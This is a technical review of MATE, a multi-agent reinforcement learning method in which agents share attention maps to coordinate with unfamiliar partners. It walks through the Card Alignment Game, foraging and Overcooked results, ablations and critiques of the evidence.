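Agents that gave up arbitrary conventions in the earlier games could usually coordinate on something else, such as an odd lever, the literal content of a hint or a card that had just moved. Benintendi and colleagues designed the Card Alignment Game to have no such cues. Two players face the same five cards, each a different colour, and score 1 if they privately pick the same card and 0 otherwise. Before they pick, they point to a card in each of seven deliberation steps.

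Two people at a table would probably each glance at a card, notice where the other was looking, and settle on one. This is joint attention, in which two people focus on the same thing and both know it. Benintendi and colleagues based a training method on it. The method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot Teaming), did far better than other-play in this game.

### Five cards in two scrambled views

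For other-play, the program draws one shuffle of the positions and one of the colours for each agent, and keeps them for the whole episode. Each shuffle has 5! = 120 possibilities, so an agent can see the cards in 14,400 ways. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, get these views, with positions numbered from the left:

| Real card | Alice sees | Bob sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1, red | 3, blue | 2, green |
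| 2, yellow | 1, red | 5, purple |
| 3, green | 5, purple | 1, yellow |
| 4, blue | 2, green | 4, blue |
| 5, purple | 4, yellow | 3, red |

If both follow the rule "pick the green card", Alice picks the card that is really blue and Bob picks the one that is really red. If both pick the leftmost card, Alice gets the yellow card and Bob gets the green one. Each rule works in only a fifth of episodes. The program has to shuffle both colours and positions. If it shuffled only the colours, "pick the leftmost card" would always work, and if it shuffled only the positions, "pick the green card" would.

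More complicated rules do no better, because whatever Alice sees, the card she picks is equally likely to be in any of the five positions in Bob's view and to have any of the five colours. All five cards therefore lie in one orbit. Without further information, a pair can match only a fifth of the time, much as players facing ten identical levers match a tenth of the time.

Benintendi and colleagues trained each method with 48 random seeds. Chance here is 0.2:

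| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Perfect | Chance |
| Other-play | Chance | Chance |
| MATE | 0.872 ± 0.008 | 0.823 ± 0.010 |

Agents trained with plain self-play agree on a colour or a position, a convention that works only with their training partners. Agents trained with other-play can't form these conventions and have no other way to agree, so they match with their training partners no more often than with strangers.

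The researchers switched the transforms off for testing, so both agents saw the cards in the same places and colours. Two people who saw the same layout might well both take the leftmost card, but the other-play agents didn't, because preferring any position or colour had earned them nothing in training.

High-entropy training, which did so well in Hanabi, also stayed at chance in cross-play, even with entropy coefficients of up to 100,000. Strong entropy leads to the policy that favours no label, which here means giving every card the same probability. A gap between self-play and cross-play remained when the agents took their most probable action, probably because the same network controls both training partners. Given the same cards, two copies of a network assign the highest probability to the same card, however small the margin, while a network from another run assigns it to a different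 one.

### Rewarding agents for attending to the same thing

Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, had already used attention to help agents cooperate. An attention mechanism in a neural network gives each part of an image a weight, and passes on more information from parts with higher weights. The weights add up to 1 and form a map of what the network is relying on. Lee and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for having similar maps. For each pair of agents j and k, it is proportional to

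−JSD(Aʲ, Aᵏ)

where Aʲ and Aᵏ are the two agents' attention maps. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the maps are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they don't overlap at all.

In one of Lee and colleagues' games, agents could gather berries for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents with the extra reward learned to catch stags, while agents with the same attention mechanism but no extra reward only gathered berries. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents focused on the same thing are more likely to try a joint action by chance, so they discover its reward sooner.

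However, they did not test the agents with partners from other training runs. In the Card Alignment Game, a pair that always attends to the green card and then picks it has identical maps and wins every time, so the extra reward does not discourage the convention. Benintendi and colleagues tried weights for this reward from 0.0003 to 1, and the agents were always perfect in self-play and at chance in cross-play.

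### How MATE works

MATE builds on other-play. It shows each agent where its partner attended one step earlier, and adds a training loss that makes this information useful. An episode of the card game goes as follows:

1. The program draws a separate transform for each agent. Since there is no earlier attention to show, it gives each agent a map with equal weight everywhere.
2. Each agent receives its own view of the cards and its partner's latest attention map. It chooses an action and produces a new map of its own.
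3. The program translates each new map for the other agent by undoing the first agent's transform and applying the second's. If Bob attends to the leftmost card in the views above, this is the real green card, which Alice sees as the purple card in position 5. Her copy of Bob's map therefore has its weight on position 5.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until the final step, when each privately picks a card.
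5. During training, the program translates all the maps back to the real layout and adds up the weight on each card. It uses these totals to compare each agent's attention with what its partner attends to now and later.

The partner's focus at any step is the card with the most weight. For the comparison, the program gives each card the value η^δ, where η is 0.9 in this game and δ is the number of steps until the partner next focuses on that card. It then scales the values so that they add up to 1. Suppose Bob focuses on the green card at this step and the next, and on the purple card from then on. Green gets 1 and purple gets 0.9² = 0.81. After scaling, these become 0.55 and 0.45, which are the targets for Alice's attention.

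If p is the share of an agent's attention on a card, q is the target for that card and T is the number of steps, the loss is

L = −(1/2T) Σ q log p

summed over both agents, all steps and all cards. If Bob stays on one card from now on, the target is that card alone. One step then contributes 1.61 to the sum if Alice gives the card a fifth of her attention, and 0.11 if she gives it nine-tenths. The program trains Bob on Alice's attention in the same way, so both do best by settling on one card early and staying with it.

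The loss applies only to attention, and the agents still have to learn from the game's reward which card to pick. Once they attend to the same card, the five cards split into two orbits, one containing that card and the other containing the remaining four. The only rule that always works without labels is then to pick the card they are both attending to. With just two cards, picking the other card would work equally well, and separate runs could learn different rules, as in the two-stage lever game.

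The attention maps of trained agents fit this account. MATE agents gradually converge on one card and pick it, while other-play agents keep attending to different cards. Even so, MATE agents fail to match in about 18% of games with partners they had not trained with and 13% with their training partners.

### Removing one part at a time

Benintendi and colleagues also trained agents without each of MATE's three main parts.

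- **Without the transforms**, agents were perfect in self-play and at chance in cross-play. "Attend to the green card" then satisfies the attention loss as well as any other way of converging, so the old convention returns.
- **Without the partner's attention**, agents did no better than with other-play. They could not have done better, because they knew nothing about which card the partner would pick.
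- **Without the object loss**, agents were also at chance, although they still saw each other's attention.

The last result is the most informative, because these agents had a way to communicate and didn't benefit from it. Benintendi and colleagues explain that a stranger can't interpret an agent's attention unless training ties it to objects. A simpler reason may also be that agents have to learn two habits together. Attending to the card you intend to pick is useful only if your partner already responds to your attention, and your partner gains nothing by responding until your attention says something about your choice. The game gives a single reward at the end, so agents may rarely learn both habits together by chance. The object loss rewards each agent for following the other's focus before this has won any games.

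It also gives attention the same meaning in every run. The designers have in effect agreed that attention to an object means "this one", and they build that agreement into the loss function. Treutlein and colleagues' revised problem would probably allow this, since the idea is general and doesn't single out any card.

### Whether visible pointing would be enough

MATE agents receive information about their partners that other-play agents lack. The fairness of the comparison depends on whether other-play agents can see their partner's pointing during deliberation. Benintendi and colleagues describe an agent's observation as its own view of the cards and a number that distinguishes deliberation from the final choice, without including the partner's pointing. If this description is complete, the seven deliberation steps are useless to other-play agents, and their game is equivalent to a single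 simultaneous choice.

In that case, 0.2 is the highest score any method could reach under these transforms without a further signal. The result confirms that the agents need a signal during the episode, but it doesn't show whether that signal has to be attention. To find out, the researchers would have to train other-play agents that can see each other's pointing, and their comparison doesn't include any.

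Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed players who face the same coordination game repeatedly and use their earlier moves as focal points. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe Haller and Crawford's solution for three options when the players have no shared labels. Both players choose at random. If they match, they repeat the choice. If they don't, both switch to the option neither chose, which guarantees a match.

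The same idea works with five cards:

1. Both agents point at random. If they match, they stay with that card.
2. If they miss, three cards are left that neither has pointed to, and each agent points to one of those at random. They match a third of the time, and again stay with the card if they do.
3. If they miss again, just one card is left that neither has pointed to, and both point to it.

The agents are certain to agree on a card by the third pointing step, with four steps left, and can then pick that card every time. This would beat MATE's 0.823 in cross-play without an attention map or an object detector. Even under a cruder rule, agents who miss could choose at random between the two cards they last pointed to. They would fail only if they missed the first time and then seven more times, which has a probability of 0.8 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.6%.

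Relabelling does not interfere with either rule, as long as the program translates pointing between the agents' views, as MATE does with attention. But a rule that works well when both agents follow it may fail when only one does. If one agent goes back to the cards they have pointed to while the other tries new ones, they will keep picking different cards until the second agent runs out of new ones. Goyal and Janssen object to Haller and Crawford's account in general on these grounds. When several rules are equally good, the players need a convention to choose among them, so they face the original problem again in choosing a rule.

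Other-play with visible pointing might therefore do very well in self-play and less well in cross-play, as in the repeated lever games. MATE could then still have an advantage, because its loss favours the same way of converging in every run. An attention map also carries more information than a pointing gesture, since it can show that an agent only slightly prefers a card. If two agents with different maps both move to the card with the most combined weight, they agree after one exchange, and exact ties should be rare.

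### Foraging for apples

In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food by standing next to it and choosing a "load" action. According to *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each agent and each item of food has a level, and loading succeeds only if the combined level of the agents loading the item is at least the item's level. In the cooperative version, every item requires all the agents to load at the same time.

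Benintendi and colleagues used this version with two agents and eight apples on a 12×12 grid. They shortened the episodes from 100 steps to 50, which leaves about six steps per apple. An agent can easily lose that many steps by going to one apple while its partner waits at another.

Conventions for this game are easy to think of. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents the software library that Benintendi and colleagues built on, describes hand-written partners that take the food in a fixed order, such as row by row from the top, in reverse, or column by column. For other-play, Benintendi and colleagues randomly flipped each agent's view horizontally and vertically. Two agents that both start at the top of their own views will then often go to opposite ends of the grid, but a preference for rows over columns survives these flips, as it would in Yōkai.

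Unlike the five cards, the apples are usually distinguishable without labels. They lie at random places, so one apple often has the smallest combined distance to the two agents, and it is the same apple in every reflected view. Each agent also sees the whole grid, so it can notice where its partner is heading. Other-play agents can therefore use distance and each other's movements to coordinate.

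The results over 12 seeds were:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.356 ± 0.057 | 0.229 ± 0.068 |
| MATE | 0.460 ± 0.002 | 0.446 ± 0.003 |

According to *JaxAHT*, the maximum return is 0.5 because each of the two agents gets half the credit for the food. If the same scale applies here, plain agents collected about 5.7 of the eight apples with their training partners and 3.7 with strangers, while MATE agents collected 7.4 and 7.1. Other-play narrowed the gap between the two scores but lowered the score with training partners. High-entropy training raised both scores but didn't close the gap. MATE had the highest score in both tests.

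These scores are weaker evidence about conventions than they seem. MATE also improved self-play, where incompatible conventions can't be the problem, so some of the plain agents evidently had trouble learning the game. The plain agents' standard error of 0.057 over 12 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 0.5, so some runs must have done very badly.

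Failed runs could account for most of the gap. Suppose three of the 12 plain runs learned nothing and the other nine scored 0.475 with any competent partner. Self-play would then average 0.356, with a standard error of about 0.06. Each apple needs both agents, so any pair that included a failed agent would collect nothing, and cross-play would average about 0.26. That is close to what Benintendi and colleagues measured, even though no two runs in this example have incompatible conventions. The scores of the individual runs would show whether some of them failed in this way.

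Training also lasted only 3 million steps, whereas the benchmark in *JaxAHT* used 30 million for its learning agents on a grid of the same size. With more training, the plain agents might catch up in self-play, and the comparison would then better measure how well each method prepares agents for unfamiliar partners.

The attention maps are some evidence that MATE helps agents choose a common target. When several apples were equally good, MATE agents from separate runs converged on the same one and collected it, whereas other-play agents each attended to their own surroundings and did not commit to an apple in time. But agents may not need an attention channel to coordinate. In *ROTATE* (2025), agents trained with a growing set of generated partners collected 89.5% of the food when playing with unfamiliar partners, without access to those partners' attention. They played a different version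 of the game, so this figure is not directly comparable with MATE's.

### A partial view of the partner's attention

In OvercookedV2, sharing the attention of the agent that can read the recipe might reveal the recipe to its partner. MATE therefore shares only the part of an agent's attention that falls within its partner's view. The agents' views overlap only part of the time, and then in at most 15 of the 50 cells each agent sees.

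MATE scored 143.3 ± 1.4 in self-play and still had the highest average in cross-play, 132.2 ± 3.0. Its lead of about 15 points over other-play is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance. The lead over high-entropy training is even less certain. But MATE's scores varied much less from run to run.

Benintendi and colleagues show one moment when the channel seems to help. The informed agent comes back to the pot carrying the ingredient the recipe calls for, and for a few steps the two agents can see each other. The informed agent's attention draws its partner's towards the ingredient, which reveals what soup to make. Without this help, the partner would have to notice the ingredient on its own.

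### What MATE requires of a partner

MATE needs a program that can identify the relevant objects, but only during training. Identifying them is trivial for five cards and easy for apples. In a kitchen, the designer has to decide which objects are relevant, so the method relies on some advance knowledge of the game, just as other-play relies on a list of symmetries.

The agents' views also have to correspond in a known way. In training, the program samples the transforms itself, so it can translate attention maps exactly. Testing used no transforms, so a partner's map fitted the agent's own view without translation. Two robots looking at a table from opposite sides would first have to work out how their views correspond.

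The largest requirement is that the partner has an attention map and shares it. Separate designers would have to agree on the map's format and how to transmit it, as well as on the training method. The agents Benintendi and colleagues tested differed only in their random seeds, so they shared all of this automatically. An agent built without an attention mechanism could not send the signal, even if it played well.

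People do not produce such maps either, and Benintendi and colleagues have not tested MATE with people. Eye tracking might supply a substitute, but people also look at things they do not intend to choose. The foraging game would be practical for trying this, because the *JaxAHT* researchers have built an online version and released 1,299 games between people and automated partners. Researchers could use those games to train humanlike partners for a first test, although the agent would still need an estimate of where a person was looking.
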